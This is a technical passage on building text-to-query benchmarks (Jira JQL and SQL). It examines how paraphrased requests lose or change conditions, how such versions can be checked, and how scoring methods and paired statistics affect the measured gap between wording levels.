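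Models also tend to write tidier sentences than people do. Dörschner and colleagues classed 17.5% of the students' questions as ungrammatical. Most of these had spelling or grammar mistakes, but in 35 the sentence itself was malformed, sometimes so badly that it was hard to tell what the student wanted. None of Jackal's four prompts includes an instruction to make such mistakes. A builder could add spelling mistakes afterwards, but not to the versions used to measure the effect of paraphrasing, because either the mistakes or the paraphrasing could then explain a lower score.

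A benchmark written by people can still contain errors. Chang and colleagues collected paraphrases from crowdworkers, and barely half of them kept the meaning of the original. Tomova and colleagues wrote the queries themselves, but they give "in the month of October" as an equivalent for a range of dates in October 2014, which leaves out the year.

### Whether every query gets every level

In SEOSS-Queries, the specific and non-specific wordings cover the same queries. The published descriptions of Jackal are less clear about whether its four styles of request do too. Frank and colleagues state that each query has four types of request, and they print several queries with all four. But they also report 100,000 queries with 100,000 matching requests, spread evenly across the four styles. If every query had four versions, there would be either 400,000 requests or only 25,000 different queries.

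Murali and colleagues repeat that each query has four wordings. Their own test set has 1,000 pairs, 250 for each style, which could mean 250 queries in four wordings each or 1,000 queries in one wording each. Frank and colleagues have released the dataset, so anyone who wants to use it to measure a gap between styles can check by grouping the requests by gold query and counting the versions in each group.

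Frank and colleagues took their results from 5,000 pairs, or about 1,250 per style. If each style has its own queries, differences in scores between styles could come from the queries as well as the wording. The styles are balanced by number of clauses, which makes large differences in difficulty less likely, but one style could still contain more version names or arbitrary text searches than another. A reader also couldn't check whether a model that failed a request succeeded on the literal version. Writing each query's request in every style avoids these problems and makes the estimate of the gap between styles more precise, and a writing model can produce the additional versions with little effort.

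### How real requests compare

The students in the study by Dörschner and colleagues were given problems to solve rather than queries to describe. Each student worked on three problems, either about a company's employees or about scientific publications, and could enter up to ten questions per problem. Some took part before their course had covered SQL, some afterwards and some both times.

Only 36% of the questions had a single clear translation into SQL. About half were ambiguous, and 15% had no translation, mostly because the students asked for information that the database didn't hold, such as readers' ratings of authors. The share with a clear translation was almost the same before the SQL lectures (36.5%) as after them (35.6%), which suggests that learning some SQL doesn't make people's questions much more precise. The comparison is weak, though, because about two thirds of the students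 in the first round already knew something about databases.

A benchmark that starts from working queries will not naturally contain requests for missing data. It can contain incomplete requests, but they differ from the students' vague ones. A student who asked about "old" employees may not have had a particular cutoff in mind, whereas Jackal's "Stale new features" was written from a query with a cutoff of exactly 90 days, which the writing model left out.

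Dörschner and colleagues recommend that builders collect questions first. Their own results show that a builder who needs one gold query per question would have to discard or rewrite nearly two thirds of a collection like theirs, and rewriting removes some of the spontaneity that made the questions worth collecting. The questions weren't entirely natural to begin with, because the students who asked them were working on set problems and no system was going to answer them.

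Records of a working system avoid that limitation. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied more than 200,000 queries to Asta, an AI research assistant. Asta's PaperFinder tool lists relevant papers, and its ScholarQA tool writes a report with citations. Haddad and colleagues compared these queries with searches on Semantic Scholar, a traditional academic search engine. Average query length varied widely between the three services, as it does between Jackal's levels.

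| Requests | Average length in words |
|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar searches | 5.4 |
| Jackal, terse | 6.7 |
| Students' database questions | 9.7 |
| PaperFinder requests | 17.0 |
| Jackal, loose paraphrase | 20.2 |
| Jackal, literal | 22.6 |
| ScholarQA requests | 37.0 |
| Jackal, close paraphrase with context | 42.8 |

The students wrote in German, which joins many compound nouns into one word, so their questions would probably be a little longer in English. The averages for Asta are high partly because a few requests are very long. Haddad and colleagues had a language model label how 30,000 sampled queries were phrased. The most common style on both tools was a string of keywords, such as "piracetam efficacy". Experienced users continued to write this way, even though the tools can handle full sentences.

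This supports including tersely worded requests in a benchmark, but Jackal's terse versions may contain more conditions than people usually state. Requests to PaperFinder contained an average of 0.6 explicit constraints, such as a range of dates or a required method, and requests to ScholarQA contained 0.8. Jackal's queries average 3.5 clauses. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Haddad and colleagues counted the topic of a search separately, but they suggest that a five-clause request in a few words is unusual.

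Real users also write long requests, but not quite like those in Jackal's Long NL versions. Asta's users wrote at length when they pasted in passages from their drafts or gave instructions in several parts, whereas the Long NL versions are long because they add a sentence or so of explanation to a list of conditions. The literal versions have no close counterpart in ordinary prose. The closest match in the Asta records is a search with explicit operators, such as OR and AND between quoted phrases, from people who already know how to write a formal query.

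The evidence on loose paraphrases is mixed. Haddad and colleagues found that 66% of PaperFinder requests described at least one idea in abstract terms, compared with 38% of Semantic Scholar searches. Their example is someone who asks why some language models "behave unpredictably when trained further" instead of typing "BERT fine-tuning instability". So people do sometimes describe a thing without using its technical name, especially when they expect the system to understand. But people searching the scientific literature often don't know the technical name, so the students, who tended to repeat the words in front of them, are probably a better guide to Jira users.

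Records from a Jira assistant would be better evidence than either study, particularly if they included people's second attempts. Haddad and colleagues found that 15% of PaperFinder users and 19% of ScholarQA users submitted a near-duplicate of an earlier query, typically within 16 minutes. Most of these near-duplicates refined the query slightly, such as by asking for a different format. Any that changed only the wording would provide two natural versions of one request, both written by the person who knew what it meant.

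## Checking that every version asks for the same thing

A writer can accidentally drop or change a condition when rewording a request, and the new version usually still reads like a sensible request. Because the gold query stays the same, a model that translates the new version faithfully returns the wrong results, and its failure adds to the gap between levels.

These errors aren't spread evenly across levels. Literal versions seldom lose any meaning, but writers can easily change the request in a loose paraphrase or terse version. If one in ten loose paraphrases asks for something else, a model that handles every wording perfectly could still score ten percentage points lower on them than on literal versions.

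### Conditions that disappear

The simplest published case is Jackal's request "Stale new features", which leaves out the 90-day limit that its gold query contains. "Stale" could equally mean 30 days or six months, and each limit would return different issues. The other three versions of the request all state the limit, as "90 days" or "three months".

Terse versions are more likely to lose conditions when the query has more of them, but a query with several conditions can still have a complete terse version. Frank and colleagues print one example for each query length from two to five clauses, and only the terse version of the five-clause query is incomplete. "Bugs with priority and crash in description updated since 2025" fits four conditions into ten words. For the five-clause query from the first section, "Unresolved issues with error in description" keeps only two. AND joins the clauses,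 so dropping one can only add issues to the result. A faithful translation of this terse version therefore returns everything the gold query returns, plus any bugs, recently updated issues and issues without an affected version that meet the two remaining conditions.

Frank and colleagues describe the terse requests as under-specified when they discuss the scores, but they accept only the results of the one gold query as correct.

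In SQL, a version of a request can also leave out columns the user wants to see. One Spider question asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries. Safarzadeh and colleagues had a language model write new questions from the gold query and the schema, and one result was "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A reader would expect the answer to name the continents, but nothing in the new question suggests listing their IDs. The reader might also take "distribution" to mean percentages instead of counts.

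Safarzadeh and colleagues present this pair as an example of different grammar with the same meaning. The two are nearly equivalent as questions about geography, but they require different queries, because a table of names and counts has two columns and the gold result has three. The prompt told the model to keep all the questions logically equivalent, but that instruction alone did not prevent the loss of a column.

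### Conditions that change

A changed condition is harder to notice than a missing one because the version still has a condition in its place. Jackal rewords the status "Open" as "still in progress", which may be such a change. An issue has only one status at a time, so if a model takes the phrase to mean the separate status In Progress, its query will return none of the issues that a query for Open would. The prompt for every loose paraphrase includes this rewording as an example, so the model that wrote them may have made similar changes in other requests.

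The loose paraphrase of the five-clause query contains a clearer error. It ends with "covering all major and minor work categories", but the query lists only four issue types, and bug is not one of them. Anyone who took "all" literally would leave out the condition on issue type. A reviewer who only counted the conditions would find five and approve the paraphrase.

Small changes in vocabulary can have the same effect. Safarzadeh and colleagues give a question about the school grade with "the greatest number of high schoolers". One paraphrase changes this to the grade that "the majority of high school students are in". Most people would understand the intent, but a majority is more than half. If the students are spread over four grades, there may be no grade with a majority, and a strict translation would then return nothing.

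Sometimes the request doesn't match its gold query from the start. Lyu and colleagues describe a payments database with two kinds of link between a transaction and an account. `FundsFrom` leads to the account the money came from, and `ReceivesTo` leads to the account that received it. One question is "How many distinct accounts have received funds from any payment transaction?" The gold query follows `FundsFrom`, while the tested model's query followed `ReceivesTo`. Lyu and colleagues list the model's answer as a schema linking error, but by their own explanation of the links, the model's query fits the question and the gold query doesn't.

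A reviewer who only compared reworded versions of that question with each other would miss the problem, because the versions could all mention receiving funds and all be wrong. The reviewer therefore needs to compare each version with the gold query.

### Similarity scores

The cheapest check is automatic. Safarzadeh and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that converts a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. The usual way to compare two embeddings, *u* and *v*, is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

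$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

On Spider, the paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original questions, and the lowest score was 0.44. After experts had looked at examples, Safarzadeh and colleagues concluded that a score above 0.6 indicates a faithful paraphrase. More than 98% of their samples passed. When Chang and colleagues built Dr.Spider, they judged barely half of their crowdworkers' paraphrases faithful. The writers and instructions were different, so the figures don't show that either check is wrong, but the 0.6 threshold may accept some unfaithful paraphrases.

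A simplified calculation helps. Suppose that each condition in a request contributes one arrow of the same length, that the arrows for different conditions are at right angles, and that the embedding of the request is their sum. If the original has *n* conditions and the version keeps *k* of them, the similarity is:

$$\mathrm{sim} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

A version that keeps four of five conditions scores 0.89. One that keeps only two of five, like Jackal's terse version above, scores 0.63 and still passes. Replacing one of the five conditions with an unrelated one gives 0.80. Real embeddings don't separate conditions this neatly, but the calculation shows that losing one condition lowers the score less as the number of conditions grows, even though it affects the query's result just as much.

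Real requests support the same conclusion. Changing "since 2025" to "before 2025" in the ten-word request about crashes leaves nine words the same, but no issue can satisfy both versions. By contrast, "Epics inactive for 90+ days" and "Large-scale tasks that haven't been changed in the last three months" share no words and are meant to express the same query. An embedding can recognise some synonyms, so its score depends on more than shared words. But a single score for the whole sentence can't show whether two requests differ by a harmless synonym or by a date limit.

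The examples that Safarzadeh and colleagues print with their scores illustrate both the use and the limits of the method:

| Original question | What happens in the paraphrases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Makers that produced cars in 1970 | They keep the year and the request for makers | 0.84 |
| "Stations" with a capacity between 5,000 and 10,000 | They all say "stadiums" | 0.68 |
| Grade with the greatest number of students | One says "majority" | 0.60 |
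| Maker of the earliest car, and its year | All five omit the request for the year | 0.53 |

The threshold does catch the last case. Safarzadeh and colleagues describe it as a possible minor deviation in emphasis, but the paraphrases ask for one piece of information where the original asks for two.

The second row shows a weakness of comparing the paraphrases with the original question. The paraphrases, which the model wrote from the gold query and the schema, say "stadiums", so "stations" is almost certainly a slip in the original question. Correcting it probably lowers the paraphrases' score, because the score measures how closely they match the original question, including its mistakes.

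Safarzadeh and colleagues also propose correcting accuracy for imperfect paraphrases. Annotators give a confidence score *CS* between 0 and 1, and the true accuracy should then lie within a margin around the measured accuracy:

$$A_{\mathrm{true}} = A_{\mathrm{para}} \pm (1 - CS)\,A_{\mathrm{para}}$$

They explore using the similarity score, *CS*, in place of the annotators. At the Spider average *CS* of 0.81, the measured 66.9% for Llama 3.3 70B would have a margin of 12.7 points either way, which is more than the 10.2 points the model lost to paraphrasing. That margin is hard to interpret because an average similarity of 0.81 doesn't mean that 19% of the paraphrases ask for something different. Similarity scores are better suited to choosing which versions a person should read first.

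### Written rules

A reviewer can check each paraphrase against a list of changes that would alter the request. For the paraphrase experiment in *SQLStructEval*, the researchers used a language model to reword 200 Spider questions and checked the results by hand. They rejected any paraphrase that changed the selected columns, what the query counts or adds up, the filters, the comparisons, the sort order, the row limit or the tables and columns involved. They also rejected any that added a condition, left out a necessary one or introduced ambiguity.

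Rules like these correspond to the parts of a query, so they would catch most of the errors above. "Distribution of countries" changes the selected columns, and "stale" leaves out a necessary limit. The model that wrote the paraphrases had been instructed to follow much the same rules, but *SQLStructEval* does not report how many paraphrases the reviewers rejected, so it is unclear how often the model broke them.

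Reviewers still need judgement to apply the rules. *SQLStructEval* includes two Spider questions with the same gold query. One asks for a list of all countries with a count of the singers from each, and the other is "How many singers are from each country?" The shorter question doesn't explicitly ask for the countries' names. A strict reviewer could reject it for changing the selected columns, but any sensible reader would include the names because the counts would be useless without them. Reviewers need a way to record that a requirement is implied. Otherwise they have to either reject natural wording or approve versions that really do omit part of the request.

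### Expert ratings

The most detailed published figures come from Lyu and colleagues. They took 700 examples, about 18% of their test set, and had a human expert and a language model separately rate each one from 1 to 5 on how well the question matched the query and how well it fitted its intended level of abstraction. A second expert settled disagreements. Overall, 92.9% of the examples passed, with the share falling from 96.3% for the easiest queries to 89.6% for the hardest.

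With a sample of 700 examples, the sampling error is about two points either way. The raters' agreement was 0.63 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reasonable for this kind of judgement, but the raters still disagreed about pairs quite often.

The average rating for the match between question and query fell slightly as the questions became more abstract:

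| Kind of question | Average match with the query (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | 4.97 |
| Logical | 4.89 |
| Business | 4.81 |
| Original, before rewriting | 4.75 |

The business-level rating is surprisingly high. Lyu and colleagues found that models scored much better on these questions when given the short notes that supply missing facts, so the questions often lacked information a model needed. Raters still considered them a close match to the queries. An analytical question can describe a query's purpose well without containing enough detail to reconstruct the query. A rater who sees the two side by side may also fill in the missing details without noticing.

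The notes could themselves be used to check for incomplete versions. The model that writes them is prompted to look for exact values, thresholds and names that the abstract question has lost, and to return nothing if it has lost none. The share of questions that need a note would therefore be a rough estimate of the share of abstract questions that are incomplete.

Frank and colleagues also had people spot-check the requests in Jackal, but they don't report how many requests these people read or how many errors they found.

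### Measuring how much information goes missing

A study of spreadsheets shows that builders can measure how much information is lost at each level of detail. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed elements such as formulas and charts from finished workbooks. A language model then wrote instructions at three levels of detail for recreating them. The full collection has 2,977 tasks, each with all three instructions.

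In one task, the user has a table of people's ages, heights and weights. The most detailed instruction gives the formula for body mass index (BMI), the cells for the results, and the data for each axis of a chart. The shortest is "Create a scatter chart in Sheet1 using Age and BMI data." It implies that the BMI must be calculated first, and the formula is common knowledge, but it doesn't specify which measure goes on which axis.

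Uniyal and colleagues classified the instructions by how well they specified the task:

| Level | Average length in characters | "Very well-specified" |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 357 | 77.9% |
| Short | 139 | 17.8% |

They don't explain how they assigned these labels, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A separate human rating supports the direction of the change. Three of the paper's authors rated 75 instructions for completeness on a five-point scale, and the average fell from 3.29 at the most detailed level to 2.71 at the shortest. The same raters found the short instructions more like something a person would write.

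Uniyal and colleagues nevertheless call the three levels semantically equivalent, because the mix of broad purposes, such as summarising or visualising data, stays about the same at every level. That shows that the instructions still concern the same kinds of task, but not that they contain the same requirements. For example, "stale new features" and "new features untouched for 90 days" both concern neglected work, but only the second specifies a time limit.

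Uniyal and colleagues' method of shortening the instructions is more useful here than the label. Before writing anything, a language model broke each task into details and scored each one 1 if it was essential, 0.5 if less important and 0 if incidental. The detailed instruction was meant to include everything, the middle one to omit details that scored 0, and the short one to keep only those that scored 1. In their test on 75 tasks, the short instructions left out slightly fewer essential details when the model wrote all three levels in order, starting with the most detailed, than when it wrote the short one directly.

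The builder of a query benchmark can count details in the same way, but can drop fewer of them. A chart without its title may still be what the user wanted, whereas dropping a clause from a gold query usually changes which records it returns, so almost every clause would score 1.

### A procedure for checking versions

None of the projects described above reports a test in which people write queries from the versions without seeing the gold query. Such a test would be the most direct way to measure whether a version contains enough information, and a builder can prepare for it by listing conditions.

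The list should cover everything in the gold query that affects its result. In JQL, that means the field, operator and value of each clause, and any grouping. For SQL, the list also needs the output columns, the sort order and the row limit. Limits are easy to overlook. One Spider question in *SQLStructEval* asks which car model has the minimum horsepower. The gold query sorts the cars and returns one row, but if several cars tie for the minimum, a reader could reasonably expect all of them.

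A reviewer then marks each condition in each version:

- **Stated:** the reviewer can point to the words that express it.
- **Implied:** a reader who knows the database would supply it without hesitation.
- **Absent:** a reader would have to guess or ask.

If the version contains a different condition instead, the reviewer marks the original one as absent and adds the new one to the list. Here are the marks for Jackal's five-clause query, with the text search split into the word and the field:

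| Condition | Close paraphrase | Loose paraphrase | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last updated by the start of 2025 | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Contains "error" | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| In the description | Stated | Absent | Stated |
| Has an affected version | Stated | Implied | Absent |
| Unresolved | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| One of four issue types | Stated | Absent | Absent |

Splitting the text search shows that the loose paraphrase, "Items that mention an error", doesn't indicate where to search. The mark for the affected version is debatable because "Linked to a specific version" probably refers to the version with the problem, but Jira can also record the version with the fix.

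Leaving a condition out of a request sometimes makes no difference on a particular database. To check, the builder can remove that condition from the gold query and run it again. If the query returns the same records, the omission can't make a faithful translation fail on that copy of the data, although it could once the data change.

The next step is to give the versions to people who know the query language but have not seen the gold query. They should have the same schema and lists of values as the models. Each person should see only one version of each request, so that they can't use details remembered from the literal version to fill in what the terse one leaves out. They write a query and note anything they had to guess. Including some literal versions helps show how often these people make ordinary mistakes, such as misspelling a field name.

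Two or three people per version are enough to reveal most problems:

| What their queries return | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The gold result every time | The version is complete enough | Keep it |
| The same result as each other, but not the gold result | The version has changed a condition, or the gold query is wrong | Correct whichever is at fault |
| Two or three different results | The wording has a few reasonable readings | Reword it, or accept a query for each reading |
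| A different result from each person | A value or condition is missing | Supply it, or label the request underspecified |

People can agree on the gold result by luck or habit, for instance if they all guess that "stale" means 90 days. Their notes about what they guessed help identify such cases. A language model would be a poor substitute for these people, since it may tend to make the same guesses as the models under test.

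Repair is the best choice for close and loose paraphrases, which are supposed to keep every condition. It often works for terse versions too, as in "New features untouched for 90+ days", which has six words, slightly fewer than Jackal's average for terse requests. The five-clause query is harder to shorten without losing a condition, and a builder may do better to drop it from every level so that all levels still contain the same gold queries.

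Accepting several answers makes sense when a user would be happy with any of them. If a request only mentions crashes, a search of the title, the description or both could be acceptable. But this makes the item easier than its literal version, which names one field and has one correct answer.

A request such as "Stale new features" has too many possible answers for that. The builder can label it underspecified and report it separately from the complete requests. It is even more informative to test the same model on both the original phrase and the repaired one, which states the missing limit, and use the difference to estimate how much of the failure comes from the omission.

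Checking every version is rarely practical. The experts who worked with Lyu and colleagues spent about two minutes on each example. At that pace, one reviewer would need about 167 hours to check the 5,000 requests Frank and colleagues used to test their models. Writing queries takes longer than rating them. A builder can instead check a random sample, with equal numbers from each level and each number of clauses, and publish the share of faulty versions at each level. If 8% of the loose paraphrases are faulty, the faulty ones can account for at most about eight percentage points of the accuracy lost at that level.

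## Scoring the versions and measuring the gap

With checked versions in hand, a tester gives each one to the model and decides whether the query that comes back is correct. The method of deciding makes a large difference. Frank and colleagues scored the answers of their 23 models in three ways and got very different averages:

| Method | A generated query counts as correct if | Average score |
|---|---|---|
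| Exact match | its text equals the gold query's, apart from spaces at either end | 0.0008 |
| Normalised match | the two texts agree once spacing, operators and keywords have a standard form | 0.099 |
| Execution accuracy | both queries return the same set of issues | 0.517 |

Two queries with the same normalised text return the same issues, so any query that passes normalised match also passes the execution check. But only about a fifth of the queries that passed the execution check also passed normalised match.

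### Comparing the text of queries

Neither text comparison accepts `issuetype = Epic AND updated <= -90d`, the correct answer to the epics request from the first section. *OptiSQL* (2026), a study of SQL generation from visual input, normalises queries further by putting conditions joined by AND into a fixed order. That would remove one difference here, but `issuetype = Epic` still wouldn't match the gold query's `issuetype in ("Epic")`.

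Text comparison also favours literal wording. A literal version lists the clauses in the gold query's order and spells out its operators, so a model that follows it closely tends to write the gold text. A loose paraphrase doesn't provide this guidance, so normalised match would probably show a gap between the two versions even if the model returned the right issues equally often on both.

Spider's official metric splits each query into clauses and compares them as sets, which allows for differences in order. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, tested the metric on the answers of 21 systems and found a false-failure rate of 2.6% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. A more serious fault for a test of wording is that the metric ignores the values in a query. It therefore can't detect failures of value grounding, such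 as searching for tasks instead of epics.

### When matching results mislead

Execution accuracy is also imperfect, because wrong queries sometimes return the right result by luck. On Spider, Zhong and colleagues found that checking results on a single database overstated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average and by 11 points on the hardest queries.

Jackal could develop a similar problem as it ages. Frank and colleagues released a fixed snapshot of their Jira data so that others can repeat the test, but a condition such as `created >= -4w` counts back from the day of the search. A few months after the snapshot, no issue is recent enough and the gold query returns nothing, unless the tester also sets back the clock. Any wrong query that returns nothing then passes. In the original test, empty results were especially common on terse requests, so an ageing snapshot could raise the terse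 scores and make the gap look smaller.

Scoring SQL queries by their execution results can also mark an answer wrong when it would satisfy the user. Asked for the oldest person, a model might sensibly return the person's age along with the name, and the extra column makes the result differ from the gold one. Rounding can also make the results differ, as when one query returns an average of 3.33 and the other 3.3333.

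Benchmarks differ in whether they penalize duplicate rows. *ETM* (2024) points out that BIRD, a widely used SQL benchmark, ignores repeated rows and row order. A list that names every customer three times can therefore pass. The check in *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (2025) first compares the number of rows and columns, and fails any answer that differs in either. Jackal avoids these problems with columns, duplicates and rounding because it compares only sets of issue keys.

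One remedy is to score each answer under both strict and relaxed rules. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) uses the differences between such scores to estimate how many failures come from column order and how many from valid extra information. Both scores are worth reporting for every level of wording, because a request that doesn't specify its columns will probably produce more extra ones.

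Execution accuracy also treats a near miss as a complete failure. *SQLMorph* (2026) proposes measuring precision, the share of returned cells that are correct, and recall, the share of correct cells that the query returned. The same measures work for Jira issues. Suppose the gold query returns 40 issues and the model's query returns those 40 plus 60 others. Recall is 100% and precision is 40%, which suggests that the model's query is missing a condition. High precision with low recall suggests an extra condition.

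*Redefining text-to-SQL metrics by incorporating semantic and structural similarity*, by Pinna, Perezhohin and colleagues, combines a graded comparison of results with a similarity score for the queries. The similarity score is less suitable for comparing levels, because it gives extra credit when the request's wording leads a model to write a query that resembles the gold query.

### How scoring errors change the gap

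Let *A* be the true accuracy at one level, *f* the share of correct queries that the scorer rejects and *g* the share of wrong queries that it accepts. The measured accuracy is then:

$$M = A(1-f) + (1-A)g$$

If *f* and *g* are the same for literal versions and paraphrases, subtracting one measured accuracy from the other gives:

$$M_{\mathrm{lit}} - M_{\mathrm{par}} = (1-f-g)\,(A_{\mathrm{lit}} - A_{\mathrm{par}})$$

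With *f* at 10% and *g* at 5%, a true gap of 20 points appears as 17. Scoring errors that are equally common at both levels therefore make the gap look smaller than it is.

If the scorer makes more errors on one version than another, it can produce a gap even when the model is equally accurate on both. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on both literal versions and loose paraphrases, but the scorer rejects 5% of correct answers to the literal versions and 25% of those to the paraphrases. Even if the scorer never accepts a wrong query, the measured accuracies are 76% and 60%. Jackal's arbitrary choices between fields, such as title and description, could cause a difference like this.

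### Running queries on several databases

To catch queries that pass by coincidence, Zhong and colleagues compare results on a set of databases, which they call a test suite. They build and use it as follows:

1. They change one detail of the gold query at a time. From `age >= 34`, for example, they make `age > 34` and `age >= 33`. This produces an average of 94 altered queries for each gold query.
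2. They fill databases with random data that fits the schema, adding values from the gold query and others close to them, such as 34 and 35.
3. They keep a database only if it separates the gold query from an altered query that none of the databases kept so far can separate from it.
4. They accept a model's query only if it returns the gold result on every database in the suite.

The test suite for Spider uses an average of 42 databases for each gold query, selected from 1,000 generated at random per schema. These databases distinguished more than 99% of the altered queries from the gold query, compared with 95% for Spider's original databases. The extra running time is modest, since running all the gold queries takes 75 minutes on one processor instead of about one minute.

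A tester with a private copy of Jira can do something similar by adding a few issues. An epic last updated 87 days ago would expose a query that uses 84 days as the cutoff, and an old task would expose a query that omits the issue type.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) translates both queries into logical conditions and uses a solver to look for a small database on which their results differ. Under this test, the accuracy of ten systems on BIRD fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points, and the system that had ranked first dropped to third.

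Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the top system's queries that differed from the gold query. They attributed only 26% of the differences to the system, 10% to an ambiguous question, and more than half to the gold query. When the gold query is wrong, a stricter comparison only makes it harder for a correct answer to pass.

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, found likely errors in 27 of 106 gold queries about financial data in BIRD. One question asks for the oldest of a group, but its gold query returns the youngest. If a test builder wrote the literal version from that query and kept the original question as the close paraphrase, a good model would pass the literal version and fail the paraphrase, and the test would record a gap caused entirely by the error in the gold query.

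Such errors also affect comparisons between models. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD and retested 16 systems. The rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order.

### Judgment by a language model

Besides checking results, a tester can ask a language model whether the generated query is right. In *LLM-SQL-Solver* (2023), the model judges whether a generated query is equivalent to the gold query. On Spider, its judgments agreed with execution accuracy in 76% to 90% of cases.

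Agreement with execution is a weak standard for a judge that is supposed to improve on execution. In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead measured each method's agreement with human experts, using 585 generated queries on which two experts had agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. Execution accuracy scored 0.26. The *LLM-SQL-Solver* method scored 0.12 to 0.20, depending on the model used as judge, and their own method, ROSE, scored 0.64 to 0.80.

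ROSE works in two stages. If the generated query's result differs from the gold result, a model first decides whether the query answers the request, without seeing the gold query. If it accepts the query, a second model call compares it with the gold query and looks for a reason to reject it. If the results match, ROSE runs only the second stage, to catch queries that match by coincidence.

On 500 BIRD questions, GPT-5 scored 55.7% by execution accuracy and 88.9% by ROSE. The gap between the two scores grows for stronger models, which Pei and colleagues attribute largely to wrong gold queries and ambiguous questions. A 33-point difference between scoring methods could hide many effects of wording.

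Testers need to check the judge too. Liu and colleagues audited GPT-4o-mini, which a company was using to check SQL queries about its customers. On a random sample, its kappa with human judgments was 0.42, while two stronger models reached 0.93 and 0.94. On a second set, drawn mainly from queries that GPT-4o-mini had flagged, its kappa was 0.04. It often rejected correct queries because their results included unusual but valid grades such as "E" and "z", which the request did not exclude. When the researchers stopped showing it a preview of the results, its kappa on the second set rose to 0.37.

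A judge may also give different verdicts on the same query. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) run their judge three times, add runs if the verdicts differ, and take the majority verdict. In their first test, on 77 pairs of queries, the judge was right 95% of the time when it called two queries equivalent but only 64% of the time when it did not. With a judge like that, a person should review the rejections first.

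A judge that sees the request can score an answer by whether it is reasonable for that wording. Given "Stale new features", it may accept any sensible time limit, but given the literal version, it should accept only 90 days. A judge that sees only the generated query and the gold query applies the same standard at every level. Using both kinds of judge gives a rough estimate of how many answers fail only because the gold query is too narrow for the wording. The tester should compare the judge with people separately at each level, because a good overall kappa could hide poor judgment on terse requests.

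### Four ways to express the gap

Once every answer has a score, let *c*<sub>*i*,*l*</sub> be 1 if the model is right on gold query *i* at level *l*, and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy *A*<sub>*l*</sub> is the average of these scores over all *N* gold queries at that level. Four measures are useful:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute gap | $A_{\mathrm{lit}} - A_{\mathrm{par}}$ |
| Relative drop | $(A_{\mathrm{lit}} - A_{\mathrm{par}}) / A_{\mathrm{lit}}$ |
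| Share correct at every level | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_l c_{i,l}$ |
| Worst-level accuracy | $\min_l A_l$ |

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and another whose accuracy falls from 40% to 30% have the same absolute gap of 10 points. Their relative drops are 11% and 25%, because the second model loses a larger share of its accuracy on literal requests. But relative drops become misleading when accuracy starts low. A fall from 4% to 2% is a 50% drop, although the model already failed nearly every literal request. Readers therefore need the accuracies as well as the gap.

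An average over levels hides the differences between them. Frank and colleagues rank models by an average that weights their four levels equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 0.603, but it scores 0.991 on literal versions, 0.860 on close paraphrases, 0.345 on terse versions and 0.215 on loose paraphrases.

The average also assumes that users phrase a quarter of their requests as literal readings of JQL. If 60% of requests were terse, 30% were close paraphrases and 10% were loose ones, the same scores would give an expected accuracy of 49%. The weights affect comparisons between models too. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 by about two points on the equal-weight average, and about 70% of that lead comes from literal requests.

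Gemini's accuracy at its worst level is 0.215, so it gets at most 21.5% of gold queries right at every level. The actual share could be as low as zero if its successes on terse and loose requests fall on different queries. To calculate it, a tester needs the results for each gold query at all four levels.

### Why it helps to use the same gold queries

Suppose a tester gives a model 400 gold queries, each in a literal version and a close paraphrase, with these results:

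| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal right | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Literal wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

Accuracy is 75% on the literal versions and 70% on the paraphrases, an absolute gap of 5 percentage points and a relative drop of 6.7%. The model gets both versions right for 67.5% of the gold queries.

With a different sample of 400 queries, the gap would be somewhat different. The standard error estimates how much it would typically vary. For paired results, where *b* is the number of queries right only in the literal version and *c* the number right only in the paraphrase, it is:

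$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{39}}{400} \approx 0.016$$

If the tester had instead used 400 queries for the literal level and 400 different ones for the paraphrases, with the same accuracies, the standard error would be:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{separate}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{400}} \approx 0.032$$

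Pairing cuts the standard error from 3.2 points to 1.6 because hard queries are hard in both versions, so their difficulty cancels out of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 8 points with pairs, and from about −1 to 11 points with separate queries. The second interval includes zero, so the same 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 1,600 separate queries at each level.

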